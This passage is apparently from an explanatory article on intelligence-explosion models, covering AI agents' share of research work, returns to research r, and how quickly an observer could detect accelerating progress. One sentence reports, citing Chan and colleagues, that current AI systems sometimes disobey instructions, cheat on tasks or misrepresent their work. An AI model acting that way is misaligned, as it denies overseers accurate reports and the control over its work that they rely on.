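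In a similar measurement, OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff, and that people were giving them more complex tasks. Li and colleagues cite these figures but caution that the figures do not measure how much effective research the agents add. OpenAI noted that growth in computing power may explain part of the change, and that people still had to steer the work.

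Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how much the Anthropic figure could matter. If AI performs 26% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, total research can rise by a factor of at most about 2.2. The formula leaves out the help that AI gives people with tasks it can't do alone, so the true limit may be higher.

Neither company's figures show that r exceeds 1. AI taking over a growing share of the work is enough to speed up progress. The speed-up would end if that share stopped growing, or if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than AI improved. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

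Today's systems also have weaknesses that require people to step in. The systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system that does well on a benchmark doesn't always make people more productive.

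AI systems have outperformed experts at other tasks. Working on their own, they have found better solutions than experts to an AI safety research problem, and in some situations AI predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

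In Tadepalli's terms, the tasks AI still fails at make up the share left to people. His capability returns depend on how fast that share shrinks, and we can't infer that rate from individual successes and failures.

### Can data settle the matter?

More data would narrow the range for r, but data alone cannot show whether there will be a singularity, because that also depends on what happens at levels of A that nobody has observed.

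In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord still counts returns above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as evidence against it. He also recommends tracking whether returns are rising or falling and how far developers can shorten the generation time, which he suggests governments could require companies to report. But he warns that the outcome is extremely sensitive to returns near the threshold of 1, so rough measurements help little there. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is very close to that threshold.

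This argument is about infinite growth, and it is weaker against a finite explosion. Whether A rises a hundredfold within ten years depends only on how it grows between 1 and 100. We could observe that whole range, but only while the growth was happening. It therefore matters for policy how early an observer could tell that progress was accelerating.

Li and colleagues answer this for a case that they made deliberately easy. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and has to decide between two possibilities: improvements arrive at a steady average rate, or each one makes the next arrive sooner by a known amount. The observer also knows the starting rate. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements it takes to reduce the chance of error to 5%, using Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β:

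| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in A by then | Average time taken | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 9 days |

Acceleration is much easier to detect when progress comes in many small improvements, because the random gaps between them average out. With 1% improvements, the observer can tell that progress is accelerating while most of the remaining time is still ahead. If progress comes in doublings, A rises more than 500-fold before the observer can be confident that it is accelerating. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

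Real observers would be worse off because they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues think this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they have not proved it. Observers also don't see each improvement when it happens. They see new models, papers and company statements, some of which turn out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

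A harder problem is that nobody knows how strong the acceleration would be. If it could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations can reliably detect it. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of this uncertainty with a range for r of 0.73 to 2.09, the same range Ho and Whitfill give for computer vision. On one reasonable reading of that range, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the singularity in the model has a 50% chance of arriving within about 17 months, a 15% chance of taking more than five years, and a 7% chance of taking more than ten.

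The long waits come from values of r barely above 1. At r = 1.01, with the same β and the same initial pace, the growth rate rises by only 0.7% each time A doubles, and the singularity is more than 50 years away.
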